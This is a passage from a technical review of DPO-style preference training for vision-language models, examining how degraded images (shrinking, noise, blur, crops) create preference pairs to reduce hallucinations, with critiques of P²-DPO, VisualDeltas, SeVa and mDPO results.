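The first rule requires both answers to have a perplexity below 2.50. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a value of 2.50 means that a typical token had a probability of 0.4. Incoherent text has a higher perplexity. The rule removed very few pairs.

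The second rule keeps a pair only if the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one lies between −0.174 and 0.208. These limits cut off the most extreme 2.5 per cent at each end. The values are so small that they must be averages per token, which is consistent with the mean perplexities of 1.76 for chosen answers and 1.79 for rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model learns little from a pair with an extreme difference, because it either ranks the pair correctly already or is too far from doing so. Of 5,733 pairs, 5,446 passed both rules.

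Neither rule tests whether the chosen answer is true. Zhang and colleagues checked this separately, using the good and bad human-written answers in their source dataset, RLHF-V. The language model Qwen3-Max compared each self-generated answer with both. It classified 510 pairs as invalid, either because the chosen answer was close to the bad human-written answer or because the rejected answer was better.

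The filter had removed 236 of those 510 invalid pairs, along with 51 others. Removing 287 pairs at random would have caught only about 26 invalid ones, so the probabilities contain information about quality. More than half of the invalid pairs still got through, and they make up about 5 per cent of the training data. The check also suggests that roughly 9 per cent of self-made pairs were invalid before filtering, much less than the 20 per cent of disputed labels that Geng and colleagues' text-only training tolerated.

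### What P²-DPO achieved

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. AMBER measures how many of a model's image descriptions contain a hallucination, so a lower score is better. MMHal-Bench uses GPT-4 to score answers for factual consistency. HallusionBench tests fine visual distinctions. "Human-corrected answers" are the original preference pairs of the RLHF-V dataset, from which Zhang and colleagues took only the images and questions.

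| Training | POPE (F1) | AMBER hallucination rate (%) | MMHal-Bench (score) | HallusionBench (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.10 | 36.4 | 1.97 | 48.16 |
| DPO on human-corrected answers | 86.38 | 34.5 | 2.08 | 51.31 |
| P²-DPO, noise pairs only | 85.84 | 34.70 | 2.30 | 51.10 |
| P²-DPO, crop pairs only | 85.27 | 33.60 | 2.26 | 52.10 |
| P²-DPO without the extra loss term | 86.17 | 33.10 | 2.33 | 53.41 |
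| P²-DPO with equal weights for both kinds of pair | 86.68 | 31.20 | 2.39 | 52.70 |
| P²-DPO, complete | 87.44 | 26.7 or 29.27 | 2.43 | 55.62 |

Zhang and colleagues report an AMBER figure of 26.7 for the complete P²-DPO method in their main comparison, but 29.27 in their ablation, the experiment that removes one component at a time. The other scores agree between the two to within 0.02 points. Both AMBER figures are clear improvements on the untrained model, but only 26.7 beats V-DPO, a variant of DPO with added visual guidance, which reached 27.3 using the human-corrected answers.

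The discrepancy also makes the smaller effects in the ablation hard to trust. Normally P²-DPO gives the crop pair more weight when the crop matches the question better than the whole image does. Setting the weights equal raises the AMBER rate by 1.9 points, which is less than the gap between the two figures for the complete method. Removing either kind of pair has a larger effect, of 4 to 5 points. Training on either kind alone does worse than the complete method, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a drop in performance, but it still beats the untrained model on all four benchmarks. It also does about as well as DPO on the human-corrected answers, which is encouraging for a method that needs no annotation.

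Newer models also improve, but by different amounts. On Qwen2.5-VL, the AMBER rate fell from 29.0 to 24.9 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 39.1 to 38.2 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter version.

### Why the model should write its own answers

People or stronger models could write more accurate chosen answers, but the usual argument for using the model's own is that they are on-policy, meaning that the model is likely to produce them. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, define an answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above a small threshold. DPO keeps the model close to the reference model, so they argue that the model can learn little from a chosen answer that the reference model would almost never write.

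They tested this with OPA-DPO, a method that turns expert corrections into on-policy answers. GPT-4V, a commercial model, corrected LLaVA-1.5's answers with as few changes as possible. The researchers then fine-tuned LLaVA on the corrected answers and on reference answers from an existing dataset, which made the model more likely to produce both. After that, they ran DPO with the fine-tuned model as the new reference model. All versions used the same 4,800 examples.

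| AMBER hallucination rate (%) | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 12.8 |

Combining fine-tuning with DPO clearly works best, but the smaller model's results give little support to the on-policy explanation. Fine-tuning alone lowered its rate by 11.5 points and DPO alone by 12.1. Together they lowered it by 23.1, which is about the sum and what two unrelated improvements would produce. For the larger model, the separate reductions add up to 14.7 points but the combined reduction was 19.0, so fine-tuning seems to have made DPO more effective. After training, both models also mentioned fewer of the objects that were actually in the picture, so some of the reduction comes from saying less.

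*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* also reports that on-policy data work significantly better, but that existing ways of labelling such data introduce extra hallucinations into the training samples. It proposes a trained classifier to detect them. Yang and colleagues see a similar weakness in self-made pairs, since a hallucination that appears in both answers goes uncorrected. For example, if LLaVA describes a nonexistent fork for both the clean and the noisy image, training on that pair won't correct the error.

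With degraded images, only the chosen answer is guaranteed to be on-policy. The model generates the rejected answer from the degraded image, so that answer may be very unlikely given the clean one. The similar perplexities in P²-DPO's data suggest that this is not a big problem when the degradation is mild, provided that Zhang and colleagues calculated them using the clean image.

### Do off-policy answers get no gradient?

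Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that an off-policy chosen answer produces no learning at all. Their argument concerns the factor that scales each pair's effect on the weights, $\sigma$ of the negative margin:

$$\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right).$$

They let the reference model's probability for the chosen answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$, approach zero. The second fraction then grows without limit, the expression inside $\sigma$ goes to minus infinity, and the gradient vanishes.

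At the start of training the model is identical to its reference, so the numerator equals the denominator in both fractions, however unlikely the answer is. Both fractions are therefore exactly 1, and the factor is 0.5, the same as for any other pair. If anything, the first update is stronger for an unlikely answer, because raising a token's raw score increases its log-probability at a rate of 1 minus its probability.

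Yang and colleagues, whose argument Zhang and colleagues build on, give the factor as 0.5 before the first update, but say it then shrinks towards zero before the answer has become likely enough for the model to write it. A numerical example makes this plausible. A corrected answer of 200 tokens might have a log-probability of −400, when the model's own answers of that length have about −115. If $\beta=0.1$ and we ignore the rejected answer, the factor falls to 0.1 once the log-probability has risen by 22, to −378. Each token is then only about 12 per cent more likely than before, and the model will still practically never write the answer. An on-policy answer loses its gradient just as quickly, but a small shift is enough to make it more likely than the rejected answer.

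This also fits Yang and colleagues' measurements on 200 heavily corrected answers. The answers' average log-probability per token hardly changed after DPO alone, but it rose considerably when fine-tuning came before DPO.

Off-policy answers get a gradient, but it fades too early. They can still be useful, since DPO alone, using corrections from GPT-4V, lowered the smaller LLaVA model's hallucination rate by 12 points. Part of that effect may come from training the model to make the rejected answers, which it had written itself, less likely.

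Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the untrained model's preferences agree with each kind of pair. The score was negative, meaning disagreement, for 68.3 per cent of the human-corrected pairs, 44.2 per cent of the noise pairs and 8.5 per cent of the crop pairs. They take this as evidence that their own pairs are easier to learn from. That may be true, but the model also has something to learn from pairs where its preferences conflict with a correct label.

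### Are the errors realistic?

The on-policy argument is mainly about the chosen answer. In *RE-ALIGN*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to how the rejected answer is produced, arguing that corrupting an image is too crude and tends to produce unrealistic, uncontrollable hallucinations. A model that has learned to avoid the strange things it says about a corrupted image may still make its usual mistakes on an intact one.

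Their alternative is to show the model a different, intact picture. A stronger model writes the chosen answer, and GPT-4o mini then blanks out the words for objects, attributes and relationships. The program looks up the most similar image in the training set, and a vision-language model fills in the blanks while looking at that image. If the completed text differs enough from the original, it becomes the rejected answer. Otherwise the program tries the next most similar image. (The description in the text requires a similarity below 0.95, while the published pseudocode has the test the wrong way round.)

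The two answers share most of their wording, so they differ little in length and style, which is an advantage over two freely written answers. However, the errors are not always natural. In one published example, the chosen answer describes young people playing football, with a girl about to kick the ball and a few cars parked along the edge of the field. The rejected answer changes the girl to a boy, which is a believable mistake, but it also describes "a few chairs parked along the edge of the field" instead of cars.

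It is unclear from these results whether retrieval produces better rejected answers than image noise does. With ordinary DPO, the new pairs hardly changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores. ScienceQA accuracy rose from 66.02 to 66.26 per cent, POPE scores rose by about 0.1 points or less, and the MM-Vet score fell from 31.6 to 30.9. Most of the improvement came when Xing and colleagues added a second loss term that uses the retrieved image as a rejected input, which raised ScienceQA to 68.10 and MM-Vet to 32.1. SeVa's noisy images had raised MM-Vet by 6.7 points with ordinary DPO, though with different questions and training settings. Xing and colleagues didn't run a fair test, which would make both kinds of rejected answer for the same images and train with the same loss.

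Retrieval also gives up some of the original idea's simplicity. Preparing the data for 11,000 images cost only about 90 dollars, but it requires a commercial model. The objection is strongest against heavy corruption that leaves the model with almost nothing to see. When a table is merely shrunken and the model misreads 48.3 as 43.8, it makes the kind of error it might also make at full size.

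## Choosing the kind and strength of degradation

If the degraded table is almost as legible as the original, the model gives almost the same answers and learns little from the preference pairs. If it is illegible, the model writes things that it would never write about the full-size table. A small test on labelled questions can roughly locate the useful strength between these extremes.

### What shrinking did to 1,584 answers

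In an appendix to *VisualDeltas*, Huang and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL each of HiTab's 1,584 test questions twice, first with the full-size table image and then with a copy at a tenth of the width and height.

| | Right from the shrunken table | Wrong from the shrunken table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at full size | 456 | 607 | 1,063 |
| Wrong at full size | 73 | 448 | 521 |
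| Total | 529 | 1,055 | 1,584 |

In this table, the model got 1,063 questions right at full size and 529 from the small copies, a quality gap of 534 questions, or 33.7 points of accuracy. The 456 questions it got right both times count towards both totals, so the gap is also the 607 it got right only at full size minus the 73 it got right only from the small copies. The drop in accuracy therefore equals the share of pairs that rank a right answer above a wrong one, minus the share that do the opposite.

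The label-free preference for the full-size answer is correct for 607 pairs and backwards for 73. In the other 904, both answers are right or both are wrong. The backwards pairs are only 4.6 per cent of the total, but more than a tenth of the 680 pairs in which exactly one answer is right.

The surplus almost disappears at milder settings. The table below lists the surplus at each setting beside the result of label-free training on HiTab at that setting. The last column is the model's average accuracy on the five benchmarks (HiTab, WikiTQ, VQA v2, GQA and MathVision), which was 51.8 before training.

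| Scale of width and height | Pixels kept (%) | Surplus of right answers at full size | Quality gap (points) | Average after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64 | −14 | −0.9 | 51.2 |
| 0.6 | 36 | −14 | −0.9 | 51.5 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 8 | 0.5 | 51.4 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 168 | 10.6 | 53.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 534 | 33.7 | 53.8 |

At a scale of 0.4, a surplus of 8 could come from many more than 8 changed answers. If 84 went from right to wrong and 76 from wrong to right, the correct answer would be the preferred one in only 52.5 per cent of the pairs whose answers differ in correctness, barely better than chance. These two numbers are invented, because Huang and colleagues give the breakdown only for the scale of 0.1. But some flips in both directions are likely, since any small change to the image can change the wording of a generated answer.

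At scales of 0.6 and 0.8, the shrunken tables gave 14 more right answers than the originals, but this difference is too small to trust. Full-size accuracy for the same model and questions is 67.93 per cent in the study's main results and 67.11 per cent in its appendix, a discrepancy of 13 questions with no degradation. The safest reading is that there is no quality gap at these scales in either direction. If the shrunken tables did give better answers, label-free pairs would teach the model to prefer slightly worse ones.

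Mild image corruption can also raise accuracy outside HiTab. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, which tested 13 models under 19 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. They kept only questions whose answers change easily under corruption, so the effect is probably smaller on an ordinary benchmark. They also found that a model can keep its multiple-choice answer while the probability it assigns to that answer falls, and that gains in accuracy can come from unstable switches from wrong to right answers.

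If a model gives 48.3 a probability of 0.9 from the clean table and 0.5 from the degraded one, it may well write 48.3 both times, and the two answers in the pair will not differ. Sampling several answers from the degraded copy would produce the misreading that has become more likely.

### How training results change with strength

For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HiTab, the two scales with a clear quality gap improved the average, while the three without one lowered it slightly from its level before training. The gain was not proportional to the gap. The gap at a scale of 0.2 was less than a third of the gap at 0.1, but the gain was about 70 per cent as large.

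Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other training sets and with the 3-billion-parameter model. These are the five-benchmark averages:

| Model and training set | Untrained | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, HiTab | 51.8 | 51.2 | 51.5 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| 7 billion, VQA v2 | 51.8 | 49.1 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 7 billion, GQA | 51.8 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 53.3 | 54.2 |
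| 3 billion, HiTab | 41.6 | 43.9 | 44.0 | 44.6 | 45.0 | 47.0 |
| 3 billion, VQA v2 | 41.6 | 45.6 | 45.8 | 45.6 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| 3 billion, GQA | 41.6 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 45.0 | 45.4 | 46.0 |

Training on pairs with too little degradation can reduce accuracy. The larger model's accuracy on WikiTQ fell from 66.4 to 58.0 per cent after it was trained on VQA v2 photographs at a scale of 0.8.

The smaller model looks like an exception, since it improved at every setting. Even at a scale of 0.8, where it read HiTab tables slightly better than at full size (60.67 against 58.96 per cent), training added at least 2 points to its average. Most of this gain came from WikiTQ, where the untrained model scored only 38.45. Training on VQA v2 raised that score to 52.20 with pairs made at a scale of 0.1 and to 52.00 with pairs made at 0.8, so the quality gap can't explain much of the gain. The smaller model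 may often have failed to put its answer in the required format, and almost any preference training on its own answers may have corrected this. That would fit its scores before training, when it did 20 points worse on WikiTQ than on HiTab while the larger model did about equally well on both. Without WikiTQ, the smaller model's average rose more with the strongest pairs (2.1 to 3.3 points) than with the mildest (0.6 to 1.6 points).

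In comparable text-only research, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (*Decomposing the Delta*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on four sets of pairs drawn from the same 3,500 mathematics problems. In the first set, the chosen answer was right and the rejected answer wrong. In the second both were right, in the third both were wrong, and in the fourth the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected answer right. All four sets raised mathematics accuracy, from about 71.1 per cent to between 71.9 and 73.0, and the first worked best. The researchers conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. But if better reasoning usually goes with right answers, the fourth set should have lowered accuracy. The gains seem at least as likely to come from a general effect of preference training, unrelated to which answer is better.

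Geng and colleagues did find that reversing their pairs made a model worse, so researchers can't rely on such a general effect. A useful control for anyone testing degraded images is a model trained on pairs with hardly any quality gap. The runs at 0.8 in Huang and colleagues' data happen to serve this purpose.

The accuracy drop predicts well which scale will work on HiTab, but not which dataset will benefit most, since the photograph datasets had small drops and large gains. Accuracy measures only whether the final answer is right, and two answers that are both right, or both wrong, can still differ in how much of the photograph they describe correctly.

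### Is there a best strength in the middle?

Huang and colleagues describe their results as an inverted U, in which moderate degradation works best and weaker or stronger degradation does worse. But they tested nothing stronger than the scale of 0.1, which they call moderate. That scale gave the highest average in all six sweeps and was best or tied for best in 25 of the 30 individual comparisons of scales.

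The claim seems to rest partly on a mistake. The paper gives 0.4 as an example of "larger degradation" that causes noticeable drops, but an image at 0.4 of its original size is less degraded than one at 0.1 or 0.2. The drops therefore come from milder degradation, and the experiment doesn't show whether 0.05 would be better or worse than 0.1.

Stronger degradation probably stops helping at some point. Huang and colleagues argue that when degradation destroys the text and cell boundaries, both responses become unreliable and the preference no longer has a clear direction. That can't be quite right for their own method, because the chosen answer always comes from the clean image, and shrinking the copy doesn't make it worse. A more likely problem is that the rejected answer becomes something like "the table is empty", which the model would hardly ever give from the clean image anyway.

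Experiments with noise show a peak. In SeVa, Zhu and colleagues used diffusion noise, which adds random noise to a picture in many small steps until little of the original remains. They also tried several ordinary ways of altering images, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each set of pairs.

| Alteration used for the rejected answer | MM-Vet score | POPE score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.5 | 85.9 |
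| Random flip | 33.7 | 86.7 |
| Random crop, resized | 33.8 | 86.8 |
| Automatic mix of standard alterations | 35.0 | 86.5 |
| Weak diffusion noise | 37.2 | 86.7 |
| Mix borrowed from the image-learning method MoCo | 37.0 | 86.6 |
| Strong diffusion noise | 34.6 | 86.6 |

"Weak" is relative here, since the scores in that row match those of the main SeVa model, which used 800 noise steps. In a separate sweep over the number of steps, the best MM-Vet scores came at roughly 500 to 800. As the noise increased, the margin between chosen and rejected answers during training kept growing, but the benchmark score did not. A large margin shows that the model can easily separate the two answers, as expected when the rejected answer is absurd. Zhu and colleagues call the answers from the middle range "hard negatives", meaning wrong answers that are difficult to tell from good ones.

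The evidence for this peak is moderate. POPE scores hardly differ between the alterations, so the comparison depends on MM-Vet, which is graded by GPT-4. The 2.6-point gap between weak and strong noise is also no larger than the effect of some unrelated choices. For example, doubling the number of trainable weights lowered the MM-Vet score from 37.2 to 33.5.

Flipping may score low simply because it leaves less training data. SeVa discards pairs with identical answers, and a flipped photograph probably produces more such pairs than a noisy one. In another test by Zhu and colleagues, halving the original 16,000 questions lowered the MM-Vet score from 37.2 to 34.8. Flipping still helped, which is surprising because it removes nothing from the picture. Zhu and colleagues suggest that mirrored text is harder to read, and their training images were book covers and photographs containing text.

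Researchers who use the degraded image itself as the rejected input also find that the strongest degradation isn't the best. *MCM-DPO* (2025) reports that results peaked at 700 noise steps, and *PEA-DPO* (2026) found that fully black images worked less well than images with only the key region removed.

Text-only results give no reason to expect steady improvement from degrading images further. Lee, Zhou and colleagues found that a wider gap in ability between the model that wrote the chosen answers and the one that wrote the rejected answers steadily improved performance on science and coding, though it hardly mattered for mathematics, the subject of the training data. But they widened the gap by taking the chosen answers from better models, and always used the same small model for the rejected ones. Degrading an image further instead widens the gap by making the rejected answer worse, and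 leaves the chosen answer unchanged.

### Shrinking, noise or blur

The kind of degradation determines which visual information is lost. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so thin strokes and small digits disappear while the layout stays recognisable. Noise adds false detail on top of the real detail. Motion blur smears edges in one direction, so an upright stroke may vanish while a horizontal one remains. Masking removes whole regions and leaves the rest sharp.

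Huang and colleagues compared the first three by training the 7-billion-parameter model on HiTab:

| Pairs used for training | HiTab | WikiTQ | VQA v2 | GQA | MathVision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 67.93 | 66.40 | 60.00 | 39.95 | 24.87 | 51.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 72.22 | 67.55 | 63.10 | 43.85 | 25.23 | 54.4 |
| Motion blur | 72.22 | 68.60 | 64.00 | 42.15 | 24.54 | 54.3 |
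| Shrinking, label-free | 71.91 | 67.15 | 62.65 | 42.05 | 25.16 | 53.8 |
| Shrinking, label-based | 71.40 | 69.90 | 63.55 | 42.90 | 25.13 | 54.6 |

Shrinking, noise and blur all clearly help, but the table doesn't support a ranking of them. The differences are small, and the study doesn't state how strong the noise and blur were or whether those pairs were label-free. If the pairs were label-free, noise and blur beat shrinking by about half a point. If they were filtered with an answer key, the fair comparison is with the last row, and shrinking is slightly ahead.

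Huang and colleagues recommend shrinking images because it takes little compute, gives the same result every time and needs no tuning. The first two reasons are sound, though the compute saved is small because each image has to be degraded only once, before training. The third conflicts with their own sweep, where three of the five scales were useless or harmful for the larger model when it trained on HiTab.

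One also cannot simply copy a scale of 0.1 to other images, because its effect depends on the size of the detail that the question asks about. If the digits in a table are 20 pixels high, they shrink to 8 pixels at a scale of 0.4, to 4 at 0.2 and to 2 at 0.1, so one would expect accuracy to hold up at 0.4 and collapse at 0.1. In a scanned page with digits 60 pixels high, a scale of 0.1 would leave them 6 pixels high and perhaps still legible. Huang and colleagues rendered the HiTab and WikiTQ tables from structured data, so their thresholds partly reflect the font size they chose.

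The right degradation also depends on the content of the images. The noise that hardly affected accuracy in Gao and colleagues' tests on mathematical benchmarks would probably have produced pairs with no quality gap. For diagrams, a useful degradation would have to disturb the link between a label and its line, which neither shrinking nor light noise does.

The degradation can be tailored to each question. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) adds strong noise (standard deviation 45) only to the region of a medical scan that the question concerns. For a question about the whole scan, such as which imaging technique produced it, the method adds weaker noise (standard deviation 12) to the entire image. Tailoring the noise makes the original and degraded images more likely to differ in the evidence that matters to the question. However, the method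 needs a second model to find the region, which makes it much less simple than shrinking the image.

### Does a larger visual difference produce a stronger training signal?

In P²-DPO, Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for wanting the chosen answer to depend on the image much more than the rejected one. They argue that such pairs produce larger gradients for the parts of the model that handle vision. (A gradient lists how much the loss would change with a small change to each weight, and training moves the weights accordingly.)

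The argument divides the weights into a group $\theta_1$ that responds mainly to visual evidence and a group $\theta_2$ that responds mainly to language. For the first group, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right],$$

where $m$ is the margin. This formula is exact. If the two terms in the brackets are nearly equal, they cancel and the visual weights hardly move.

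Next comes a measure of how much the answer depends on the picture:

$$I(Y;F_v\mid P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(Y\mid F_v,P)}{p(Y\mid P)}\right].$$

Here $Y$ is the answer, $F_v$ the visual features and $P$ the question. Suppose a model gives the answer 48.3 a probability of 0.02 from the question about the company accounts alone, and 0.5 when the table is included. The natural logarithm of 0.5/0.02 is about 3.2, so this answer adds a lot to the average. An answer that is equally likely with and without the table adds nothing.

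Zhang and colleagues then assume that the more an answer depends on the image, the larger its gradient for the visual weights. When a person corrects a few words in an answer, both versions depend on the image about equally, and the two gradients nearly cancel. When the rejected answer comes from a degraded image, its gradient should be small. If the chosen answer's gradient has an average length of at least $\alpha$ and the rejected one's is at most $\varepsilon$, their difference has an average length of at least $\alpha-\varepsilon$.

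Only the first and last steps are strictly mathematical. The division of the weights is a simplification, supported by examples from other models. Zhang and colleagues state the link between visual dependence and gradient size as a proposition in the main text, but they label it an assumption in the appendix and do not prove it. They also describe as heuristic a further step that connects the argument to Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to its weights.

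The argument's weakest point is its assumption that the rejected answer has a small gradient. The model wrote that answer from the degraded image, but in the response-contrast pairs that the theory describes, training scores it given the clean image. An answer that ignores the table may be very unlikely when the table is legible, and unlikely answers tend to have large gradients. If both gradients have a length of 5, the guaranteed minimum length of their difference, $\alpha-\varepsilon$, is 0. The difference can still be large if the gradients point in different directions (about 7.1 if they are perpendicular), so the conclusion may be true, but because of the gradients' directions rather than their lengths.

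A larger gradient is not necessarily more useful. If an answer differs from its correction only in saying "four" planes instead of "six", much of the gradient cancels, but the remainder relates to the count. P²-DPO also trains with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's updates by the typical size of its recent gradients, so making all gradients larger would change little.

Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the gradients. They found that the share of attention that goes from the answers to the image rose from 19.7 to 20.6 per cent during training. This fits the argument but doesn't test it, because there is no such figure for training on human corrections. Attention to the correct region also increased less across the whole network than the rise from 14.7 to 18.7 suggests. Those numbers match the figures for a single layer, and the ratio averaged over all layers went from 5.54 to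 5.64.

The theory also predicts that stronger degradation produces a stronger signal. If a stronger signal should produce a better model, SeVa's results contradict this prediction. P²-DPO doesn't follow the prediction in practice, since it erases the key region only mildly and discards pairs with extreme differences in probability. The argument gives a reason to want some visual difference between the answers, but it doesn't specify how much.

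### Running a severity sweep before training

Measuring the quality gap takes little computation compared with training, so it is worth doing first. A few hundred questions with known answers are enough, even if the training will not use labels. With 500 questions, the model would answer each one twice from the clean image and once from each of four smaller copies, for example at 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 of the original size, giving 3,000 short answers in total.

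The second clean run shows how many answers change by chance. If 10 per cent of the answers flip in random directions, a gap measured on 500 questions can be off by nearly 3 points either way. A sweep of this size is large enough to distinguish the 33.7-point gap on HiTab at a scale of 0.1 from the 0.5-point gap at 0.4, but not to distinguish 0.5 points from zero.

For each setting, it is best to record all four groups, not just the difference in accuracy. A surplus of 50 questions could come from 55 helpful pairs and 5 backwards ones, or from 150 helpful pairs and 100 backwards ones. Label-free training would suit the first case much better. In the second, an answer key would remove many misleading pairs.

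A degradation's effect on the model needs to be measured, because labels such as "mild" and "severe" are an unreliable guide to it. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), noise at the highest of five standard levels lowered a LLaVA model's accuracy on GQA only from 61.9 to 57.4 per cent.

A large gap can also come from absurd answers, so the sweep should include a check of the rejected answers. This can be done by computing how likely each one is under the clean image, which needs no answer key, or by reading 50 of them. The training needs plausible errors, such as 43.8 for 48.3. Repeated replies that the picture is unreadable mean that the degradation has gone too far.

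The sweep narrows the choice but can't settle it, because the gap doesn't predict the size of the gain. Training on two or three of the promising settings is worthwhile, and at least one should be stronger than the expected best. Otherwise the result won't show whether a stronger setting would do better, which is also unclear from Huang and colleagues' sweep because the best scale was the last one on the list.

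## Using the degraded image itself as the rejected input

An image-contrast pair keeps the degraded image in the training data as the rejected input and uses the same answer on both sides. Interest in this design grew in 2024, after an experiment suggested that ordinary DPO can raise a vision-language model's score without teaching it much about images.

### Preference training without the images

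In that experiment, Wang and colleagues, who developed mDPO, used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs. They did this once with the images and once with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions on which GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. Wang and colleagues call this problem unconditional preference, meaning that the model learns what a good answer generally looks like, regardless of what the image shows.

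The result sounds worse than it is. DPO with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so the test compares two small gains on 96 questions. The pairs came from Silkie, a dataset of answers by 12 models, which probably differ in length and style as well as accuracy. A model can learn differences in length and style from the text alone. Pairs made with degraded images should suffer less from this problem, since without the table of company accounts, the wording gives no reason to prefer 48.3 over 43.8. But in Huang and colleagues' data, the answers from shrunken images were consistently longer, so a model could learn to avoid long answers without seeing any images.

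In *V-DPO*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the learning depends on text. Before and after DPO on response-contrast pairs, they computed the gap in log-probability between the accurate answer and the hallucinated one. The gap grew by 18.5 with the image and by 7.6 with zeros in place of the image features, so about two fifths of the improvement didn't depend on the image. For image-contrast pairs, the growth without image features is always 0, because both sides have the same question and answer and the model can tell them apart only by their images.

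### One answer under two images

The image-contrast loss in mDPO has the same form as the DPO loss, but the image changes instead of the answer. Here $m_w$ is the clean image, $m_l$ the degraded one, $q$ the question and $y_w$ the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,q)}\right]\right)$$

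The model should give 48.3 a higher probability when it sees the full-size table than when it sees the shrunken one, and the loss falls as the ratio between the two probabilities grows relative to the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gives 48.3 a probability of 0.5 with the full-size table and 0.05 with the shrunken one. The answer is already ten times more likely with the full-size table, but at the start of training the model still matches the reference, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693, as for any other pair.

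The model can widen the gap by raising the first probability or lowering the second. With $\beta=0.1$, raising the first from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the loss only to 0.684, while cutting the second from 0.05 to 0.005 lowers it to 0.585. Cutting the second doesn't directly help someone who shows the model a clean table, but it may help indirectly if the model has to rely more on the digits to tell the clean image from the degraded one.

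The loss can even fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely under the clean image, provided that it falls further under the degraded one. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues add a term that they call an anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)}-\delta\right)$$

They set $\delta$ to 0. In the first section's example of DPO's weakness, the loss was 0.554 whether the chosen answer's log-probability had risen by 2 or fallen by 1. The anchor adds 0.598 in the first case and 0.744 in the second, so the loss is now lower when the chosen answer has become more likely. The anchor discourages a fall in the chosen answer's probability but doesn't rule it out. The full mDPO loss is the equally weighted sum of the ordinary DPO loss, the image-contrast loss and the anchor.

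### What mDPO achieved

The table shows the results Wang and colleagues reported in 2024. In Object HalBench, models describe pictures in detail, and the figure is the share of descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the picture.

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench (score) | Object HalBench (%) | AMBER hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, untrained | 2.11 | 43.0 | 64.9 |
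| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 58.9 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 | not given |
| DPO and image contrast | 2.50 | 34.3 | not given |
| mDPO (all three) | 2.96 | 27.0 | 37.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untrained | 2.19 | 54.7 | 34.7 |
| DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 24.5 |

On Bunny, the two additions separately raise the MMHal-Bench score over DPO by 0.08 and 0.22 points. Together they raise it by 0.68, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. This fits the arithmetic above, since the anchor prevents the easiest way of lowering the image-contrast loss without improving answers to clean images.

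About half of that 0.68 comes from twelve false-premise questions, which ask about something the picture doesn't show. On these, the score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. On questions about object attributes, the untrained model scored 3.92, higher than with DPO (3.25) or mDPO (3.08). mDPO seems to have improved Bunny's ability to detect whether an object is present more than its ability to recognise the object's details.

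Wang and colleagues also compared different kinds of rejected image by their hallucination rates on Object HalBench. An unrelated photograph gave 40.7 per cent, no better than leaving out the image contrast (40.3). A mix of standard alterations gave 32.3 per cent. Their default, a random crop of "0–20%", gave 27.0 per cent, while a crop of 20 to 50 per cent gave 33.7. An unrelated photograph is presumably too easy to reject, because the model can tell that the answer doesn't fit without looking closely.

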